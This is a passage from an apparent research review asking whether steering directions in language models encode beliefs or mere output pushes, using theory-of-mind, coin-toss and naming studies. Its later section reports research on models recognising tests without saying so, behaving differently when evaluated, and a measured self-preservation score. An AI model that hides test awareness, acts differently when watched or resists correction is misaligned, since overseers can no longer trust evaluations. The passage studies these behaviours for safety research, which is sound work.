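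The direction may not be specific to beliefs, though. When Mistral had to infer a character's belief from their actions, steering raised accuracy on false beliefs from 22% to 38% but lowered it on true beliefs from 91% to 73%. Steering would have both effects if it made the model favour whichever answer no longer matched the world, regardless of what the character believed.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) gives direct evidence for such a general signal. The researchers found three directions in Qwen2.5-14B, one from stories about people who miss a change, one from photographs taken before a change, and one from Python code. In the code, `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values after `a` changes, while `b = a` does not. They then measured how each direction affected the model's answers to the belief stories, using *logits*, the scores that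 a model converts into probabilities. Compared with random directions, the photograph direction moved the model's preference towards the other answer by 23.2 logits, the belief direction by 20.9 and the code direction by 15.6.

The shared signal seems to mean "this representation differs from the present world". Later attention heads use it to look up either the old location or the current one, wherever the story puts them, so it is descriptive rather than a trigger for a particular word. But "belief direction" is too narrow a name for it. The tests with photographs and code were needed to show this, because transfer between questions about people can't distinguish a signal about beliefs from a broader one.

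### Answers about actions, and actions

The "action" in the lever task is an answer to a question about what an agent should do. The model never pulls a lever, so the experiment compares three kinds of report. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to collect a key and unlock a door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still moved into it.

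These reports came from separate runs of the model. The question about the wall may have caused the model to compute something it had not computed when it moved.

The researchers also steered along a direction associated with particular moves, which produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Okcu and colleagues warn that this shows only that their edits failed to control the move, not that the model ignores the information. Changing the written reasoning worked much better. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5% of cases even where it had been at least 95% sure of its original choice.

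Prompting can also narrow the gap between identifying a character's mental state and using it to predict what the character will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder about the character's mental state raised the accuracy of these predictions to 63.2%. The model could therefore use the information in many cases where it normally didn't, though the remaining errors may have other causes.

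### Whether a state that only informs reports is a belief

Suppose a better experiment confirmed that some state changes what a model reports about its partner but never what the model chooses. The state would still be descriptive, because it helps the model answer correctly only when the state matches the partner's situation. It would also partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, since one use of beliefs is to answer questions. But it would be less belief-like than a state that also guided choices.

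When a person says that the ice is thin and then walks onto it, observers usually look for another explanation before they deny that the person believes it. The person may have forgotten, or may want something on the other side badly enough. Models need the same caution, and researchers can test the explanations separately:

- The model may form the judgment only when someone asks for it. In that case, a probe that reads the judgment correctly during the question should not find it while the model chooses an action.
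- A strong default may outweigh the judgment. Steering should then change the log odds of the action even if the chosen action stays the same.
- The computation that selects the action may not use the judgment at all. A probe should then find the judgment during the choice, while steering it leaves the log odds unchanged.

Only the last is a routing failure of the kind Majumdar and colleagues describe. Even then, "belief" seems an acceptable name for the state if the researcher says which outputs it affects. Without that qualification, the name would suggest that researchers can use the state to predict what the model will do, when they can only use it to predict what the model will say.

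### Training on first-person reactions

Researchers can also test how far a belief reaches by instilling it through training and looking for effects on tasks that don't appear in the training data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. GPT-4o generated about 343 reactions from each of six beliefs about the self: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. The six sets used the same events and questions and differed only in the reactions.

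If the models had learned only a gloomy or cheerful tone, all three negative beliefs should have had similar effects. If they had learned specific beliefs, each belief should have had its largest effect where it was most relevant. Before running each task, the researchers predicted which pair of beliefs would matter most. The table gives results from one training run of Llama-3.1-8B. Each value is the score after training on the negative belief minus the score after training on its positive counterpart.

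| Behaviour | Worthless − worthy | Unlovable − lovable | Incapable − capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | −12.6 points | −6.2 points | −4.7 points |
| Answering "I don't know" | +2.7 points | +2.7 points | +6.8 points |
| Giving up on hard problems | +13.6 points | +3.2 points | +13.0 points |
| Stated confidence (scale of 1 to 9) | −2.44 | −1.36 | −2.33 |
| Accuracy in social reasoning | −9.2 points | −8.8 points | −8.2 points |

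The first two rows show belief-specific effects, and the predicted pair had the largest effect in all five sets of trained models. Wu and colleagues attribute the changes in the other three rows, and in tests of trust, to negative or positive tone regardless of the belief. Some results fell between these two patterns. For example, the incapable models were more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong, but in two of the three base models the worthless ones were almost as likely to stop.

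Lost knowledge does not explain why the incapable models chose "I don't know" more often than the capable ones. Without that option, both answered about the same number of questions correctly. On the questions that both got right, the incapable models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often once it was available. They also had not simply learned the phrase, since it appeared in only 4 of the 343 incapable reactions and in 5 of the worthless ones.

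This is better evidence for a belief than a change in tone would be, but a tendency to avoid committing to an answer could also explain it. Stated confidence should be one of the clearest signs that a model judges itself incapable, yet training on worthlessness lowered it just as much as training on incapability did. Putting the belief in an untrained model's prompt reproduced the effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The trained models may therefore be playing a character, in which case the "belief" could be closer to a supposition.

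Wu and colleagues also tested steering across questions. They found a direction for each belief using only questions about immediate thoughts, then added it to the untrained model. This moved the model's choices on questions about coping, memory and the causes of events towards the same belief, by up to 13.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. But these were still choices among written replies expressing the six beliefs. The study did not report whether the direction alone would make the model answer "I don't know" to a factual question.

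The trained models also favoured replies that fitted the belief when the prompt was only "Say something". After the researchers subtracted this general preference in Llama-3.1-8B, the shift towards the trained belief fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to that belief. So much of what the models learned was a preference for certain replies in any situation, whereas a person's belief about their own ability would normally matter more in some situations than others. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses, and they did not test whether contrary evidence would change it.

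## How an installed belief responds to new evidence

Someone who thinks a coin is fair should change their mind after seeing ninety heads in a hundred tosses, but more slowly if they had already seen about equal numbers of heads and tails in a thousand tosses. An experimenter can test whether a steered model responds to evidence in the same way by installing an answer, adding evidence against it to the prompt, and measuring how quickly the answer changes. The result bears on a disagreement about whether steering changes the model's beliefs or only its output.

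### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering changes beliefs. On their account, a model weighs a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, against its absence. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, and steering changes how probable the concept was before any evidence arrived. Together they give

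$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *o* is the odds of the concept, which is its probability divided by the probability of its absence. The term *b* is the log odds with no steering and no examples. Each unit of steering strength *m* adds *a* to the log odds. The last term is the evidence from *N* examples, where γ sets how much they count and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less.

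Suppose *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With no examples, the model gives the persona's answer 1.8% of the time. It needs 16 examples to reach 50%, because the square root of 16 cancels the −4. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds cuts the number needed to four.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with five personas, three of them narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic and two nihilistic. For each persona, the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, after a prompt containing up to 128 examples answered in character. They fitted the four constants for each persona, then predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, and as well or almost as well in three other models. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to adopt the persona, with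 a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. It worked on a task where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels (0.96), and somewhat less well for traits that models already tend towards, such as an interest in science (0.87).

These fits are impressive for four constants, but they are fits to averages over 100 prompts at a time. They also hold only for moderate steering. Beyond a certain strength, the share of in-character answers drifted to 50% regardless of how many examples the prompt contained.

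### A push on the output gives the same curve

The log odds between two answers equal the difference between their logits. If an experimenter adds a constant to the logit of one answer, the log odds rise by that constant whatever the prompt contains, which is what the term *am* describes. So we can't tell from the fit whether steering changed a belief. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* describes the same problem in experiments on human perception. A shift in someone's response curve can come from a change in what they perceive or in their criterion for answering, and we can't distinguish the two from behaviour alone.

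The design rules out a vector that simply favours "Yes". The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so such a vector would help on one half and hurt on the other. Reversing it would have the same average effect, but reversing the actual vectors had the opposite effect. However, a disposition to answer as the persona would, whether that means "Yes" or "No", would be a directive state, and it could also add a constant to the log odds.

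Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case where steering was a push towards a word. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct judged every conclusion in their test to follow from its premise, even "Alice is married to Alice" from "Alice is married to Bob". Adding a vector at a late layer made it label such contradictions correctly. But when they added the same vector on valid inferences, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% as the model began to call them contradictions too. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the logit of the answer word, without a vector, gave the same accuracy as steering. The vector also worked when they added it only at the final label, but had no effect when they added it only during the reasoning before the label.

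The size of an effect doesn't show whether a representation is belief-like or action-like, because directly changing the output can also have large consequences. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a vector trained for the last layer of a mathematics model, where no later layer can process it. The vector worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of a solution, and it recovered over half of the improvement from full training.

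Adding more examples to the persona task would not distinguish a changed prior from a constant push. When there are only two hypotheses, the prior log odds and the evidence add together under Bayes' rule, so both explanations predict the same behaviour however many examples are added. They predict different behaviour for a quantity with many possible values, such as a coin's bias.

### Content and weight

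Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of heads, and every value is equally likely at first. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, an ideal observer predicts heads on the next toss with probability

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so both predictions are 0.5. After one more head, the first rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or 0.51, because it was based on many more tosses.

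*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's *content*, which is what it predicts now, from its *weight*, which is how many tosses the belief counts for when new ones arrive. An ideal observer counts every toss equally, so after 40 tosses its belief has a weight of 40.

A constant push behaves differently from a belief of any finite weight as new evidence arrives. Suppose two otherwise ideal observers both predict heads with probability 0.72. The first has seen 12 heads in 16 tosses, which gives 13/18. The second has seen 8 heads in 16, which gives 0.50, but a vector multiplies its odds of heads by 2.6 and raises its prediction to 0.72. The table shows how their predictions change with new tosses, a quarter of them heads.

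| New tosses | Record of 12 heads in 16 | Record of 8 heads in 16, plus the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 1,600 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The installed belief approaches 0.25, the proportion in the new tosses. The pushed answer never falls below 0.46, because the evidence changes the underlying belief but not the push.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence, π, and in *m* new tosses, κ. They then fit

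$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa \qquad \text{and compute} \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope *a* (unrelated to Bigelow and colleagues' *a*) measures how much the answer still depends on the old evidence, and *S* measures how much it depends on the new evidence. A record of 64 tosses followed by 16 new ones is easy to check because the ideal predictions all have a denominator of 64 + 16 + 2 = 82.

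| Old record | 4 heads in 16 new tosses | 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 | 21/82 = 0.256 | 29/82 = 0.354 |
| 48 heads in 64 | 53/82 = 0.646 | 61/82 = 0.744 |

Raising π from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the prediction by 32/82, so the slope *a* is 64/82, or 0.780. Raising κ by the same amount raises the prediction by 8/82, so the slope *S* is 16/82, or 0.195. The weight is then 16 × 0.780/0.195 = 64, as it should be. If a model's answers moved half as far as they should, both slopes would halve and the weight would still be 64.

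### Six ways to set a belief

Li and colleagues set beliefs about a coin in six ways and then gave the model the same new tosses after each.

| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | a record of 8 to 64 tosses, in order | the number of tosses |
| Summarized | only the counts of heads and tails | the number of tosses |
| Told | a probability from a source with a stated track record | depends on the source |
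| Instructed | an instruction to assume a probability | infinite |
| Steered | a record, plus a direction for more or fewer heads | that of a real record with the same content |
| Transplanted | activations from the end of a 64-toss record, copied into an 8-toss one | 64 |

Each belief is measured in two ways. The *continuation* is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the text. The *estimate* is its answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads is on the next one. For an ideal observer, all of these would imply the same probability of heads, as coherence requires.

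The study covered nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. In the smallest ones, the continuation and the expected count could disagree almost completely. When Llama-3.1-8B was shown a record of 64 tosses, its continuation followed the record with a slope of 0.74, but its expected count did so with a slope of only 0.02. When it was told the coin's rate instead, the slopes were 0.01 for the continuation and 0.99 for the expected count. In some models, then, stating a coin's bias barely affects the continuation, which may partly explain why Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that examples of tosses outweighed an explicit statement of the bias.

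The weights were also far from ideal. Across the nine models, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 observations when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues also paired records and summaries that produced nearly equal estimates of the next toss. After the same 16 new tosses, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record in four of the six models they ran locally. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

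Li and colleagues propose that the models recompute their estimate from the text they can attend to each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of evidence. When the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything after the record, Llama-3.1-8B kept 34% of the content and 29% of the weight, although it had processed the remaining 16 tosses with the hidden ones in view. The researchers also failed to write weight in directly. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 64 tosses was worth 21 observations. A record of 8 was worth only 2 to 3 after they added the difference between long and short records to it, and about 2 after they copied in activations from the end of a long record.

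Writing the counts down made a large difference. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they usually listed the old counts, added the new ones and divided. They then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer generally followed the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both forms close to correctly, though the researchers couldn't switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning step. GPT-6 Sol weighed records close to correctly but gave summaries of 64 tosses a weight of only 39 to 49.

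### Sixteen tosses against a steering vector

To steer the models, Li and colleagues took the difference of means between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. They added or subtracted it once, at the last 4 or 16 positions of a 16-toss record, and read the continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the resulting gap in the model's answers was about as large as the gap between real records with 75% and 25% heads, or larger.

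They then measured *retention*, the share of that gap remaining after more text. For an ideal observer with 16 old tosses and 16 new ones, retention is 18/34, or 0.53. The table gives the range of retention across the layers and numbers of positions they tried. For the neutral passage, it includes only the four-position edits.

| What remains of the content | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
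|---|---|---|---|
| Real record, after 16 tosses | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Steered, after 16 tosses | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| Real record, after a neutral passage | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Steered, after a neutral passage | 1.56 to 1.66 | 1.00 to 1.07 | 0.59 to 0.60 |

The neutral passage described a town library and was as long as the 16 tosses. Without it, the collapse in the two 8B models could have been due to distance, or to the models overcoming the edit on their own, as models sometimes do. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B occasionally interrupted itself with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still on. In the coin experiment, the steered content survived the library passage but not the tosses, so the tosses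 caused the collapse. The models also responded to the new tosses about as strongly as they did without steering.

Qwen3.8-27B kept the steered content at least as well as the content of a real record. Three quarters of its layers replace attention over earlier text with a *recurrent state*, a running summary that each token updates. An edit may survive in these layers because it enters the summary, whereas the 8B models' answers depend on attention to the earlier text, which doesn't support the edit. This fits the re-reading account, but it rests on one model, which also belongs to a newer generation than the two 8B models.

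In Qwen3-8B, the model's estimate about the coin differed by 0.21 between real records with 75% and 25% heads, but steering moved it by at most 0.05. Steering therefore changed the prediction of the next outcome but had little effect on the answer about the coin, as a push towards "H" or "T" would. In Qwen3.8-27B, steering at 16 positions moved the estimate about half as much as real records did. The Llama-3.1-8B result is uninformative because real records hardly moved its estimate either.

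Li and colleagues also tried steering at every position, including the new tosses, which is closer to what Bigelow and colleagues did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector then added a constant to the log odds of heads, which further evidence did not remove. This agrees with the equation, but it doesn't show that the belief was firmly held, because the researchers added the vector again at every new token.

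*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the opening of a reply can shape the rest. The paper suggests that this could be due to a lasting belief-like state or to the words already written, which the model reads as it continues. Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by supplying all the text themselves.

A single probability can also hide differences in content. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned both the average and the spread. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions moved quickly to the new average, but they became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 could bring the average to 500, but with a much wider spread than the numbers the researchers were trying to imitate. More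 generally, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering does, so a steered model that gives the same answer as a prompted one may still be in a different internal state.

### How to read a fast collapse

The collapse in the 8B models shows that the steered state lacked the evidential weight of a real record. It does not show that the state was action-like, because a belief based on very little evidence would collapse too. An ideal observer who had seen only three tosses would retain 5/21, or 0.24, of the content after 16 more, as much as the most durable edit in Qwen3-8B retained.

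The collapse also doesn't prove that the state was a belief. The library passage contained no heads or tails, so it can't show whether the steered content collapsed because of evidence about the coin or would have collapsed after any recent string of H's and T's. Sixteen tosses of a different coin would separate these explanations, because a belief about the first coin should persist through them, while a tendency to write "H" next might not.

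Durability is just as ambiguous, because how firmly a belief seems to hold can depend on how it is challenged. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared ways of implanting false facts in language models. When challenged, models gave up facts implanted by prompting or by editing their weights, but kept most of those implanted by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. However, a model fine-tuned to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

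If a state did not respond to relevant evidence, however strong, that would be a stronger sign that it is action-like. The experimenter would add the vector once, follow it with 16, 64 and then 1,600 tosses, and find that the shift in the log odds never shrank, as in the column for the push. None of the single edits behaved this way. Even in Qwen3.8-27B, retention of an edit at 16 positions fell from 0.60 after 8 tosses to 0.40 after 16 and 0.19 after 32.

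The experimenter should still ask more than one question. After being told a rate and then shown 16 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the rate when asked about a hundred future tosses, but did when asked about the next one. The models also mostly did not revise a probability that they had been instructed to assume, which is sensible for a supposition. A state that does not respond to any evidence could therefore be a supposition or a push, so the experimenter should also swap the words for heads and tails, which would help to tell them apart.

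To run this test on harm, an experimenter could ask the model what share of a sender's messages are harmful, steer its answer from a quarter to three quarters, and then add more messages from the same sender. If the model held a belief about the sender, a long run of harmless messages should bring its estimate down close to where it would have been without steering. Asking "is this request harmful?" wouldn't work, because the question has only two answers and so can't separate a changed prior from a push.

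## How directions get the wrong name

Researchers usually name a direction before anyone runs tests like these. They may take the name from the examples that produced the direction, from the behaviour that steering changes, or from another model's description of it. Any of these names can be wrong even when the experiment behind it worked.

### Names from examples

Researchers usually name a difference-of-means direction after how they chose the two sets of examples. Confounded examples are a well-known cause of wrong names, but well-matched examples can also lead to them.

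Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for a Llama 2 chat model from 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. They presented the same samples in seven formats. In one, the answer was already filled in when they recorded the activations. In others, the model had not yet answered, and instructions or examples pushed it towards or away from the behaviour. Vectors built from different formats for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average they steered about equally well.

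A researcher can derive one honesty vector by contrasting honest and dishonest written answers, and another by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions not to be. The second vector seems more likely to capture a disposition, but a researcher would call both "honesty".

Steering made the answer that shows the behaviour less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so for the worst datasets the vector's name was no better than chance as a guide to its effect. Steering worked worst where the differences for individual examples pointed in scattered directions. Averaging scattered differences still produces a vector, which is then given a name even though it may not represent any single property.

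### One behaviour, many directions

Adding different directions to an activation can change the output in the same way. Suppose an output depends only on the sum of two numbers in the activation. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−1, 2) raises the sum by 1. The first two vectors are perpendicular, and the third has a cosine of −0.45 with (1, 0), so it points partly the opposite way. An experimenter who sees only the output can't tell the three apart.

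Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For a small enough push, the change in the model's logits is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where *J*, the *Jacobian*, lists how much each logit changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then for any β

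$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta Jv_0 = Jv$$

The vectors $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ make up the *null space* of *J*. In the example, it consists of the multiples of (1, −1). Whenever the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as *v*.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in practice. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space of each prompt's Jacobian. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts, and those activations varied along only 57 to 139 dimensions. However, pushing activations along a dimension where they seldom vary may still affect the output strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not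 check their estimate against the Jacobian.

The experiments are less convincing than the argument. They used directions for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a trait's direction barely changed how strongly classifiers detected the trait in the output. But the combined vector still contains the whole original direction, so it should produce a similar amount of the trait unless the added vector interferes.

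The additions also fell outside the null space. When they were as long as the original direction, they shifted Qwen's logits 85–105% as much as the direction itself did, while a vector in the null space would not have shifted the logits at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the direction with a random one of equal length shifted the logits more. Geometry alone predicts this, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one does. If the model responds about equally to all directions, adding should shift the logits about 0.71 times as much as replacing, and in Qwen the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73.

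They also compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This supports the argument more directly, but two vectors can also give similar scores because neither has much effect. Braun and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared steering with each vector to no steering and found that each format worked on average.

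Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter for deciding between a belief and an action, because adding a component that has no effect on any output under any prompt can't turn a judgment into a disposition. The ambiguity matters when vectors agree on the output someone measured but differ on others, as *j* and *d* do. Measuring a second output can separate them. If another answer depends only on the first of the two numbers in the example, then (1, 0) raises it by 1, (0, 1) doesn't change it and (−1, 2) lowers it by 1.

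### Names from another model

A researcher can also ask a language model what a vector means. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. The online post *Dreaming Vectors* tested how far to trust these answers by searching for vectors that would make an oracle for Gemma 2 9B give a chosen answer.

The search continued until the oracle, asked which group of animals the model was thinking about, gave "Bird" a probability above 99%. With one such vector added, Gemma answered a request for five animals with a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. A second search added a penalty for changing Gemma's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. The oracle gave "Bird" an equally high probability for the new vector, but Gemma now listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Its list without steering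 had included a penguin. At more than three times the strength, the text became incoherent and still included no birds.

The result held in three attempts, but the author found it reliable only for birds. The search was also designed to fool the oracle, so it doesn't show how often an oracle misnames a direction found in the ordinary way. Some vectors found without the penalty had odd effects too. One that the oracle read as "the user is a man" produced a list of men's clothes only when the author subtracted it. Another produced a list of men's clothes in Dutch.

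### Directions for recognising a test

Oracles have also had trouble with natural activations in research on whether models recognise that they are being tested. Pre-release tests can give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, so researchers look for a direction that carries this recognition and steer against it. The direction they find might carry the judgment "this is a test", a disposition to say so, or something that affects the tested behaviour directly.

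Whether a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to whether it has judged that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

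Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six open-weight models, the direction separated benchmark prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. It barely predicted which replies would mention a test, but at least 93.9% of replies didn't mention one, so there was little to predict. Steering towards "evaluator" made models mention tests, and in Qwen3-8B the average rating for such mentions rose by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers measured no other outcome of steering, so a push towards writing about tests would explain the result as well as a changed judgment about whether the model was being tested.

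To give Qwen3.5-27B a different way to signal a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained it on invented documents about a family of models that write § whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training mostly removed talk of tests from its reasoning. The researchers then steered the trained model with a direction from the original Qwen, which almost never writes §. The table gives the percentage of replies containing §.

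| Prompts | No steering | Steered to "test" | Steered to "deployment" | Told "deployment" | Told "not a test" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| Misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

This is a kind of response remapping. A direction that only promoted words like "test" should not have promoted §, so the steering acted on something more general than a particular word. It might still have acted on a disposition to signal a test by any means the model had. That disposition would now produce §, because the training replaced talk of tests with that symbol.

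The two columns for "told" also suggest that the direction's name is imprecise. The model treated "this is deployment" as compatible with a test, and only "this is not a test" reliably removed the symbol. Researchers often build these directions by contrasting tests with deployment, as if the two were mutually exclusive.

The direction was also bad at predicting which prompts the model would mark with the symbol. Just before the model began to reason, the direction's median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.485, no better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.931 on one set, but the opening word of the prompt alone gave 0.973 on that set. The best trained probe had a median of 0.661 and the best oracle question had 0.632. If the model relied on this direction to represent "this is a test", its activations should have been further along the direction on prompts it later marked. Unrelated noise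 along a difference of means could hide such a signal, so the result is evidence against the direction representing that judgment but doesn't rule it out.

"Recognising a test" may be more than one thing. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but it was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had suspected that someone was checking its behaviour. Safety researchers worry mostly about this suspicion, and they can learn little about it from the symbol.

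### Effects on behaviour that bypass recognition

A change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that recognition changed. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) held fixed the neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. Mentions of tests almost disappeared, and the model refused less often. It also refused less often on questions where it had not mentioned a test before the intervention, so the loss of those mentions can't fully explain the drop in refusals.

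They divided the fall in refusals among three causes. The missing words accounted for 4–10%, and the neurons' direct contribution to a refusal direction, which is unrelated to recognising a test, accounted for 48–57%. Weaker recognition could explain at most the remaining 39–47%, because that share would also include the effects of any other internal changes.

Feng and colleagues also found that a probe for test recognition gave lower scores after the intervention, even with the text held fixed. This is the most direct evidence that an edit changed more than the wording, but it has two weaknesses. They built the probe from the difference between activations at the answers "Testing" and "Deployment", and read it at layer 63, close to the output, so it may partly detect those words. Also, in one comparison, made before the model had written anything, intervening on random neurons lowered the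 score by 1.07, compared with 1.98 for the chosen neurons.

Steering in opposite directions can also have the same effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-Thinking's self-preservation score fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when the model was steered against test recognition, and to 27.0% when it was steered towards it. If the direction carried only a judgment that raises or lowers the score, steering in opposite directions should not lower it both times. The scores varied a lot, so this may be noise. In a Llama-based model, steering against recognition left the score nearly unchanged, while steering towards it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%.

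Developers run such experiments on their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports how inhibiting test recognition affects the model's behavior in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also measured effects on deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. Evaluators care about these outcomes, but the intervention could change any of them through a direct effect like the one on refusal. Better methods are increasingly needed, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model's awareness of being tested or graded is significant and "not always verbalized".

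The main experiments by Heidari, Donnelly, Feng and their colleagues measured mentions, symbols, probe scores and refusals, but not whether steering changes what the model infers about its situation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking the model directly may itself suggest a test. An experimenter could ask about consequences instead. Suppose the model is handling a bank transfer in a simulated office. If steering made it judge the situation to be real, it should now expect the money to move and the customer to exist. If steering only stopped it from mentioning tests, it should still treat the customer as invented. With Donnelly and colleagues' model, the experimenter could also steer towards "test", add the sentence "this is not a test", and see whether the symbol disappears, as it did without steering.

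### Truth directions

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track what the model treats as true or what it is about to assert. In a model that answers honestly, the two match, so the direction's accuracy on plain statements can't show which one it tracks.

Lies and edited premises can distinguish a judgment that a statement is true from a tendency to say "True", but the experiments described earlier disagree. Ying and colleagues' ordinary truth probes fitted neither reading. The effect of Tiwari and colleagues' edits looked more like a weaker tendency to say "True". Schouten and colleagues' edited premises gave the best sign of a judgment, but the experiment didn't test the model's answers. These experiments used different models, layers and training statements, so "truth direction" may well name several kinds of state.

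For the "truthfulness" direction that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, a classifier rated how truthful the output seemed from the text alone. A direction that made the model write in a sincere or factual style could therefore have scored well whether or not the statements were true.

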